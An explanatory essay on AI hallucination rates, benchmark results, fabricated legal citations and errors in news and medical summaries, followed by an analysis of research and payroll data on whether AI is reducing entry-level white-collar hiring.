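Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares Argon with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on the older questions. Astra got 63% right with a 51% hallucination rate, and Argon got 50% right with a 15% hallucination rate. Their net scores were almost the same, at 43 and 42, because the test deducts only one point for an error. If it deducted three points, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a confidence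 threshold of 75%, Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 28. Someone writing a pub quiz might still prefer Astra, but I would not want a pharmacist to choose it over Argon.

Rates also change with the settings and the questions. Users can choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort but 4% at medium. For v1.1 of its benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, though the model hadn't changed, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%.

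Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions". The rate is a share of the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions. Voss also puts Carbon among the models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If so, it hallucinated on at most 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%). Reading the rate as a share of all questions would overstate GPT-6.2 Astra's errors much more, giving 59 per 100 questions instead of 12–21.

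### Have rates fallen since 2025?

Models now get far fewer questions wrong. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more correct answers than wrong ones, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so it got about 49 of every 100 wrong. On the same version of the test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got about 19 wrong, and the best net score was 44. Some of this gain may come from models having seen the questions, because Jackson and colleagues had published part of the set.

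Google's improvement is more striking because its models learned to abstain. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 in late 2025 and beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points. Those figures imply that it got about 53% of answers right and 40% wrong. Argon got slightly fewer right (50%) but only 7% or 8% wrong. A company can evidently remove most wrong answers while losing few correct ones, at least on a test that tells the model to abstain when unsure.

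Models' tendency to guess has risen as well as fallen. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in September that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a guessing rate of 92%, worse than GPT-5's, before GPT-6 Astra lowered it to 51%. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% and its successor's was 59%. So when a leading model doesn't know something, it may still be more likely to guess than to admit it, a year after OpenAI researchers explained why models do this.

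### Answers from documents and the web

AA-Omniscience tests memory alone, but many people use chatbots that search the web or read a file first. Google DeepMind's FACTS Leaderboard, published in December 2025, covers both situations. In its document test, the model must fulfil a request using only a long text it is given. A response fails if grading models find that it doesn't address the request or that it makes claims the text doesn't support. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, passed this test 69% of the time. It scored about 84% on questions that required a search engine and about 76% on questions it had to answer from memory.

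Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* oversimplifies the results when it says the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. The overall score of 69% averages four tests, including one about images, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored only 46%. A response can also fail because it is unhelpful or incomplete, which isn't hallucination. The results are also a year old, and current models would very likely do better.

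A model can still give an unfaithful answer when it has the right documents, as with the legal research tools mentioned above. Some newer tests therefore give no credit for work that contains an invented fact. A legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey applies this rule to any material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

### Invented citations in court

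Courts provide the best public record of hallucinations that did damage. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. Most involve fake citations. Charlotin leaves out cases that rest only on an opponent's accusation, though he makes some exceptions where a court discussed AI use without confirming it.

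The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers for a client suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had persisted instead of admitting the mistake.

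Simon Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls thinking at the time that the publicity would teach other lawyers to be careful. It didn't. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The database thus grew by about four cases a day in the first of these periods and about five a day in the second. (Voss gives 1,598 US cases by June 2026, but that must be the worldwide total, since the US count was still lower in October.)

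These numbers measure how often courts catch and record the problem. Some of the growth may reflect judges and opponents looking harder, or Charlotin finding older decisions. Nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write, so we can't calculate what share of them contained fake cases. Charlotin told NPR that the database had probably missed "many, many, many more" such filings.

Penalties vary widely. Voss mentions lawyers who were ordered to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but granted part of the lawyer's motion anyway. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Fines are also a bad measure of the damage because they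 don't include the hours that the opposing side and the court spend looking for cases that don't exist. Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained about this waste in January.

All of this damage came from errors that somebody caught. If a judge relied on a fake case and nobody noticed, the wrong side might win, and the database would not record it. Undetected errors should be rarer in court than almost anywhere else, because an opponent has a strong motive to check every citation and can do so in minutes, while an office memo has no opposing counsel to check it.

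### News, research and medicine

The largest study of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Voronoi, a data graphics site, describes this as the share of cases in which assistants "misrepresented news content", but the category is broader. Significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information and invented details, affected 20%.

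Hallucination in the sense used here affected at most about a fifth of the answers, and probably fewer. That is still a lot for a news service. But the study didn't test human journalists on the same questions or track what readers did with the answers, so it can't show whether people ended up worse informed than they would have been otherwise.

Invented references have also reached published work. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, announced that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 fake citations in 51 of them, or about 1%. Peer reviewers, many of whom study these models, had missed them. A fake citation doesn't mean that a paper's experiments are wrong, so the finding is stronger evidence of poor checking than of harm to science.

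In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after an academic who knew the field noticed references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the revised version that it had used an OpenAI model. It stood by the report's recommendations.

Medicine has better figures, because researchers can compare a note with the conversation it records. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had a model write up 450 consultations under 18 setups. Doctors checked all 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 191, or 1.47%. They judged 84 of these to be major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

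The 1.5% rate is lower than the figures for AA-Omniscience, but it is a rate per sentence, and each note had about 29 sentences. There were therefore roughly two hallucinations for every five notes, and nearly one major one for every five. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day would have to find five or six major errors among some 870 sentences. With better prompts and a better workflow, the researchers reduced major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. The researchers worked for a company developing this kind of software. Their study didn't follow any patients, so it measured errors that could have caused harm, not whether they did.

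It is also unusual in having a human comparison. Doctors forget things, journalists misquote people and lawyers misread cases. If an AI note replaces a worse human one, the patient is better off even if the note contains a hallucination. For most kinds of work, no one has measured people and models on the same tasks with the same definition of an error, so it is hard to say how much damage AI adds to what human errors already cause.

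### How many errors get through

The damage depends on how many answers people use, how often those answers are wrong, how often someone catches the error, and how much harm each missed error does. An improvement in one factor can be offset by a decline in another. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 answers are wrong and users catch nine errors out of ten, so they miss 20 of the 200 errors. If a better model halves the error rate, but users trust it more and catch only seven errors out of ten, they miss 30 of the 100 errors.

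Experiments suggest that the worry about trust is realistic. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors were given six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for those who got sound advice. All 44 had taken a course in using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small and used written cases, and real advice would rarely be wrong half the time. Even so, it shows that assigning a trained person to check AI output doesn't guarantee that they will check it.

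There are good reasons to think the harm will shrink anyway. The leading models make far fewer errors per question than they did a year ago, and Google's results show that a capable model can abstain often. Checking is getting easier too. Charlotin has built a program that looks for hallucinated references, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Software can mostly solve the problem of fake citations by looking up each one in a database. Checking whether a real case supports the argument, or whether a patient really mentioned chest pain, is much harder to automate.

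The argument that the harm will grow is based on how people use the models. Charlotin's count rose tenfold in 15 months while error rates on tests were falling, and better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. More people use AI for more of their work, and they have less reason to check it as errors become rarer. The remaining errors are also likely to be ones a busy reader would miss, because a model that is good in a field will tend to make plausible mistakes about it.

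Agents add a further problem because they act on their own output before anyone reads it. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't notice or repair its errors, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%. In practice, agents catch some of their mistakes, for instance when code fails to run, but a false belief about a customer's contract may produce no error message. Jackson and colleagues point out that models which misjudge their own knowledge also use tools badly, searching when they don't need to and failing to search when they should.

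Models can be unreliable even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions to see whether a model gets them right every time. The best model did so on 92.4% of the questions. A person who asks once will usually get the right answer, and may never learn that the model is unreliable on that question. A company whose agents ask it thousands of times a day will get some wrong answers, and won't know which ones unless it has another way to check.

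## Why AI would replace junior workers first

Language models make mistakes, so companies that use them still need people who can recognize a wrong answer, and those people usually have years of experience. This is one reason many economists expect AI to hurt junior workers before senior ones. Employers may cut junior jobs mostly by hiring fewer beginners, rather than by laying off the ones they already employ.

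The claim is mainly about office work, such as programming, law, finance and customer support. Its proponents expect employers to hire fewer beginners in these fields because AI can do much of their work. People often confuse this with claims about exposure to AI, layoffs or unemployment, but entry-level hiring in a profession can collapse while layoffs and unemployment stay low. Suppose AI can speed up half the tasks of a trainee accountant. Those tasks are exposed to AI, but nobody has lost anything yet. If the firm then takes on six trainees instead of ten, its hiring has fallen, but it has laid off no one. Unemployment rises only if the other four look for work and can't find any. If they take jobs in a shop or go back to university, the unemployment rate won't change.

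### How researchers score exposure

AI exposure is a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Much of the research relies on scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They took a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and had people and GPT-4 sort the work into three classes:

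- E0: a language model saves little time or makes the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half, with no loss of quality.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on top of a language model could.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. The lowest estimate, α, counts only E1 tasks. The middle one, β, also counts E2 tasks at half weight, and the highest, ζ, counts them fully. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, then α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%. Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where more than half were.

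These scores come from people who knew language models well but mostly didn't do the jobs they were rating. They are also based on the models of 2023, and developers have since built much of the software that was hypothetical under E2. More fundamentally, a task counts as exposed whether AI would help the worker or replace them. The scores also apply to whole occupations, so a first-year lawyer and a senior partner get the same one. We can use them to identify which professions to watch, but not to explain why beginners would suffer most.

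It also doesn't show how much people actually use AI. Economists at Anthropic compared what AI could do with what people were using Claude for, and found that AI could in theory handle 94% of computer and math tasks but was handling only about 33%, according to Fortune's *The white-collar jobs most exposed to AI, according to Anthropic's own data* (2026). They had in mind a well-known 2009 study that judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, IBTimes UK reports, the employment data showed no such loss.

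### Why employers would cut junior hiring

Junior work tends to depend on codified knowledge, which is written down and can be taught from texts, while senior work depends more on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. In investment banking, for example, filling in a financial model follows a standard procedure, but choosing the right model and noticing when a number looks odd takes judgment (Ide, 2025, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*). Language models learn from text, so they pick up codified knowledge most easily. They are also easier to train on work with a clear right answer, because a program can grade it, and employers can check such work more easily.

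A law partner used to give contract review to an associate because the partner's own time was too expensive. AI can draft the review in minutes, and the partner only needs to check it, as they would have checked the associate's. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano describes a "supervision threshold". People above it know enough to catch an invented fact or a hidden security flaw, so AI multiplies what they can do, while people below it compete with AI but can't supervise it. Hallucination therefore gives senior workers some protection that juniors lack, though more reliable models would reduce it.

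The way people use AI fits this account. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that use of Claude leaned toward automation for tasks typical of junior occupations and toward augmentation for tasks typical of senior ones. They also found that, in US job postings after 2023, companies building AI into their operations became less likely to list exposed tasks in ads for junior jobs, but not in ads for senior jobs.

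A company that needs fewer juniors can dismiss some or stop hiring. Dismissals can lead to severance pay, legal trouble and unhappy colleagues. Leaving a vacancy unfilled costs almost nothing, and the number of juniors still falls as some leave or are promoted. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at these companies fell mainly because they hired less. Juniors there became less likely to leave, compared with juniors elsewhere.

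The decline began soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when AI could automate far less than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers were looking ahead. A company that expects AI to do a job in two years has a reason not to fill it today if dismissing people is costly. They can't test this directly with their data, but if they are right, some young people lost opportunities because of a forecast, and hiring could recover if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

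### Why firms train beginners, and why they might stop

Beginners often cost more than they produce, and firms hire them partly as an investment. Take a junior who earns 60,000 and produces 40,000 in the first year. The firm also expects 30,000 in profit from the junior's later work, after allowing for the chance that they leave, so it gains 10,000 by hiring. Now suppose AI can do most of the first-year work, and the junior adds only 15,000 to what the firm would produce anyway. The expected return falls to 45,000, and the firm would lose 15,000 by hiring. The junior's ability and prospects are the same as before, but their first-year work no longer offsets enough of their salary.

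The firm's calculation omits what the junior and later employers gain from that training. Suppose they gain a further 40,000. Hiring would then bring in 85,000 for a cost of 60,000, so the economy would benefit, but the firm would still lose 15,000. The economist Gary Becker pointed out long before language models that firms underinvest in general skills because rivals can poach the people they train. Garicano explains that law firms got around this by billing clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covered the cost of the training before the associate could leave. Without that income, each firm does best if another firm does the training. If they all leave it to others, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

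Garicano and Luis Rayo have modeled this bargain. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) summarizes the result as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises both the floor, which is what an apprentice must know to be useful, and the ceiling, which is what a fully trained worker can produce. In Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI*, a career is certain to remain at least as profitable as before if a fully trained worker produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who can just outperform AI.

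A simplified version shows where e comes from. An apprentice with knowledge k produces k a year and can leave at any time. The master keeps this output for T years, and then the apprentice goes free with full knowledge K. To keep the apprentice from leaving early, the master must teach slowly enough that waiting for K is always worth at least as much as leaving now. If people discount future income at rate r, the apprentice can have at most k(t) = K·e^(−r(T−t)) after t years. The master's profit in today's money is then K·T·e^(−rT), which is highest when T = 1/r. With that T, the apprentice starts with K/e, or about 37% of full knowledge.

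AI that can replace only people below the 37% level doesn't change this arrangement. If AI reaches 60%, the apprentice has to start there, which halves the length of the training and cuts the master's profit by 17%. If it reaches 90%, the profit falls by 74%. A higher K would offset some or all of the loss, so the ratio matters more than AI's ability alone.

In Ide's model, novices want to work with the best experts but can offer only their labor in return, because banks won't lend against tacit knowledge, which they can't repossess. Each novice eventually becomes as skilled as their mentor. If novices and experts are equally numerous and each working expert needs five novices, the best 20% of experts train everyone. If automation reduces the need to four, these experts let some novices go, and the best 25% of experts now train everyone. Output rises at first, because machines do the routine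 work better and more experts are producing. But one novice in five now learns from a weaker mentor and later becomes a weaker mentor too, which can slow growth for generations.

No entry-level job disappears in this example, so the damage might not show up in employment figures at all. AI can also improve training. If it lets the best experts run more projects at once, they may take on more novices and spread good practice faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went.

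A shortage could develop even if nobody poached staff and everyone could borrow. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model a career in which people move from junior to senior work. Suppose juniors earn 40 and seniors 60. In their model, automation that does junior work 10% more cheaply lowers junior pay to 36 and raises senior pay to about 64. Lifetime pay is nearly the same, but more of it comes late, so fewer people choose the career and the economy's long-run output falls. If automation instead halves the cost of junior work, junior pay drops to 20 but senior pay rises to about 95. The gains from sufficiently productive automation outweigh the loss, so mediocre automation is the most worrying kind. Asriyan and colleagues also found that US industries more exposed to the automation of junior tasks later lost more employment, though they measured robots and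 ordinary software, not language models.

In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) expect a shortage of seniors to correct itself in some cases. When AI makes workers more productive, firms in their model freeze junior hiring, run short of experienced staff some years later and then hire many juniors. The usual pyramid, with many juniors and few seniors, eventually returns. If AI instead mainly helps juniors learn faster, firms permanently need fewer of them for each senior. Some executives want to avoid the shortage. Friebel and colleagues quote Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, who called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because in ten years nobody would have learned anything.

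### What a bad start costs

A later hiring boom does little for the people who graduated during the freeze, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort". Research on recessions suggests that a bad start can lower earnings for years. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), by Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, found that Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and the gap took about ten years to close. They had started at lower-paying employers and recovered partly by moving to better ones. Ide also cites work by Oyer and Arellano-Bover that found a young worker's first job had lasting effects on earnings and skills.

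These studies are an imperfect guide to AI. Recessions end, and graduates can then move into the jobs they missed, while AI might remove those jobs permanently. But a recession affects most of the economy at once, whereas a graduate who can't find work as a programmer today may do well in a field less exposed to AI. People who graduated after ChatGPT appeared have been working for four years at most, so it is too early to know whether any loss will last.

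### The case for expecting more junior jobs

Hosseini and Lichtinger cite several experimental studies in which AI helped novices more than experts on the same task. These gains can reduce demand for novices, because a firm with a fixed amount of work needs half as many beginners if each can do the work of two with AI. Novices benefit if they can take over work that used to require a senior worker, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift of this kind in job ads.

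Faster learning would also help, but Friebel and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Some workers improved faster with AI support, while students with unrestricted access did worse on exams once they lost it.

Cheaper output can also increase demand. If AI doubles what each worker produces and prices fall by half, a firm keeps all its staff as long as customers buy twice as much. That seems plausible for software, which many small businesses would like more of, but less so for audits, since a company doesn't want a second one each year just because the price has fallen. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei himself made a version of this argument in May 2026. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. Whether this helps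 beginners depends largely on whether that 10% requires experience.

Firms can also redesign junior jobs so that beginners direct AI and start on harder work sooner. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* reports that these jobs are already changing as AI streamlines or absorbs tasks such as research, data cleanup and basic coding. Mollick told Mills that most of the chief executives he talks to know that replacing all their staff with AI would give them no competitive advantage. But even a firm that believes in training still risks having competitors poach the workers it trains.

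Governments could share the cost. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training in judgment. In the example above, a subsidy of just over 15,000 would make the junior worth hiring again. A salary below 45,000 would have the same effect, if the junior could live on it.

### What people forecast

Amodei made the best-known forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025, saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The jobs could disappear without unemployment rising that far if the people affected find other work.

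Amodei's tone has changed several times since. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", and in May he made the more hopeful argument about the remaining 10%. In June he wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever governments did to limit the harm, according to *Anthropic's Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026). That warning no longer included a number, but permanent job loss would be worse than a temporary spike in unemployment. Fortune (2026) adds that he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and proposed better data on displacement, incentives for employers to keep workers and, if the demand for labor falls permanently, measures such as a universal basic income.

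Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is less worried than Amodei. He wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise US unemployment noticeably within a year. The rate was 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg notes that McCrory agrees hiring of young workers has weakened in jobs exposed to AI. The two forecasts are compatible because McCrory's ends in mid-2027 and Amodei's runs almost three years longer.

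Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios for 2030 that the company's economists published in September 2026. In the mildest, AI affects the economy about as much as the internet did. In the middle one, AI does half of all knowledge work. In the extreme one, the number of people in cognitive jobs falls by 21.5% from its mid-2026 level and unemployment reaches 11.9%. Amodei's 10–20% unemployment figure therefore matches the most extreme scenario his own economists modeled, and they gave no probability for any of the three. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises.

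Opinions outside the company are equally divided. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose Stanford team found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, that he expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and "10 times faster". Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, predicts much smaller productivity gains and calls much of the discussion of them "brainless", by which he means speculative. Small gains would not necessarily spare beginners, because in Asriyan and colleagues' model the harm comes from mediocre automation. Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson agree that companies should use AI to complement workers. Edwards, an economist whom Platformer interviewed, rejects the idea of a jobs apocalypse but thinks the United States should still prepare for mass unemployment, because it already does too little for people out of work.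 Edwards would start by overhauling unemployment insurance and health care.

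## What employment data show about young workers

If AI is replacing junior workers first, young people should be falling behind in the occupations most exposed to it, and US payroll records show that they are. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that by June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. This shortfall is the entry-level gap. Economists disagree about how much of it AI caused, and several studies of other data find a much smaller effect or none.

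### The Stanford payroll study

The records come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5–5 million full-time workers in any month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into fifths by β, the middle of Eloundou and colleagues' three AI exposure scores. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists programmers, proofreaders and interpreters among the most exposed occupations, and bus mechanics and power-line installers among the least.

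The researchers measure changes from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Part of the 19% gap is growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. When a graduate who can't find a programming job takes a warehouse job instead, the exposed group has one worker fewer and the less exposed group has one more, and both changes widen the gap. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in those occupations fell by 11%, or about six workers, while growth elsewhere added about four, so total employment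 of young workers fell by 2%. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35–40.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the August 2026 revision of their study as six facts:

1. They see no widespread job losses from AI. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations are 19% behind, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35–49 grew by about 10%.
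3. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025.
4. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people. Young workers did not leave exposed jobs at a higher rate than before. They left at a lower one.
5. Employment has fallen mostly where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly assists workers, employment has been flat or has grown.
6. Employers have adjusted the number of jobs much more than base pay.

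The gap grew by about four points in 11 months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, after growing by 15 points in the previous 32 months. Both percentages are plain comparisons. The 13% in the first version isn't directly comparable, because it came from a regression that controlled for changes affecting a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Lichtenberg reported growth of roughly half a point a month, which fits the earlier 32 months better than the last 11. AI improved drastically over the past year, but the gap doesn't seem to have widened any faster.

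The regression with firm controls has also become less convincing. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match jobs to occupations, they reran it with the original rules for which firms to include. For the most exposed fifth, the estimated decline shrank from 11.7 log points (roughly, percent) to 5.3, an estimate that could easily be due to chance. For the second most exposed fifth, it rose from 10.5 to 12.8. It is odd for an effect of AI to be clearer in the second group than in the first, though other versions of the regression find a significant decline in both.

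### Does the pattern fit the way people use AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do to measure how much AI replaces work (automation) or assists with it (augmentation) in each occupation. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth for workers aged 22–25, about 4% lower for those aged 26–30, and almost no difference for those over 40. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2% higher growth among people aged 41–49. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might cause the gap, since there is no obvious reason that a rise in interest rates would affect automated occupations most and spare older workers in them. But the data cover only one company's models, and Claude itself classified the conversations.

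The researchers also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. They used an OpenAI model to rate thousands of job titles on how much of each kind the job requires. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers holds when the researchers account for how many people in an occupation have degrees.

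The finding on pay covers only base pay, which leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares. These make up more of people's income in highly exposed jobs than in other jobs, so employers could be paying young people less in ways the data don't record.

### Does the gap exist outside ADP's clients?

The ADP sample contains too many large firms and too many occupations exposed to AI to represent the country, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. At the ADP firms, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey it fell only 2 points behind, and the margin of error includes zero.

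The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points at ADP firms and 21 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers were 7 points behind at ADP firms but 25 points ahead in the survey. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affects the survey's totals for 2024. Using the raw number of responses raises the survey's overall gap from 2 points to 5. The evidence is therefore quite good for the office jobs that people worry about most, but it does not support applying the 19% to the whole economy. Some of the missing workers may also have gone to firms outside the sample, including small new ones.

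Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired*, used government records that link employers to their employees. The records identify industries rather than occupations, so Tucker compared industries more and less exposed to AI within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline was mainly due to reduced hiring, and most sectors of the economy showed the same pattern.

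Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover while fewer people are hired if the workforce has shrunk. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers and hires 20 a year. If it shrinks to 85 young workers and hires 17 a year, its hiring rate is back to 20%, but it hires three fewer people each year.

A second Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), groups people by college major. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This shift could explain why base pay looks stable in the ADP data. The salary of a junior programmer can stay the same while someone who would have become one earns much less in a shop. Data grouped by occupation count that person as a shop worker, so they miss the loss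 that grouping by major captures.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences could have caused the gap even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing occupations that are similar in one respect at a time. The table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. It covers firms with records going back to 2018.

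| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17 |
| Share of job ads that offer remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | 8 |

Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. The reply is good but not decisive, because the estimates of sensitivity come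 from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't separate young workers from older ones, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected junior office jobs.

Tucker estimated how industries respond to unexpected changes in interest rates. AI-exposed industries were not especially sensitive on average, but these changes might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. Tucker found no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring. Interest rates therefore probably explain some of the decline in employment, but most of it needs another explanation.

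In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' regression with firm controls, the decline becomes notable only in 2024. They accept that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier losses. This is plausible, because few firms had reorganized any work around AI by early 2023. Attributing all the losses since ChatGPT's release to AI therefore exaggerates AI's effect.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains only part of the decline. Technology companies hired huge numbers of people during the pandemic and may simply have been shrinking back to normal, but leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Longer records show that by mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about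 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were over by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

A simple correction should have stopped at the old level. But these figures also show that exposed occupations had been losing ground for two years before ChatGPT existed. Whatever caused that decline may have continued afterwards, and the data don't show when, or whether, AI replaced it as the cause.

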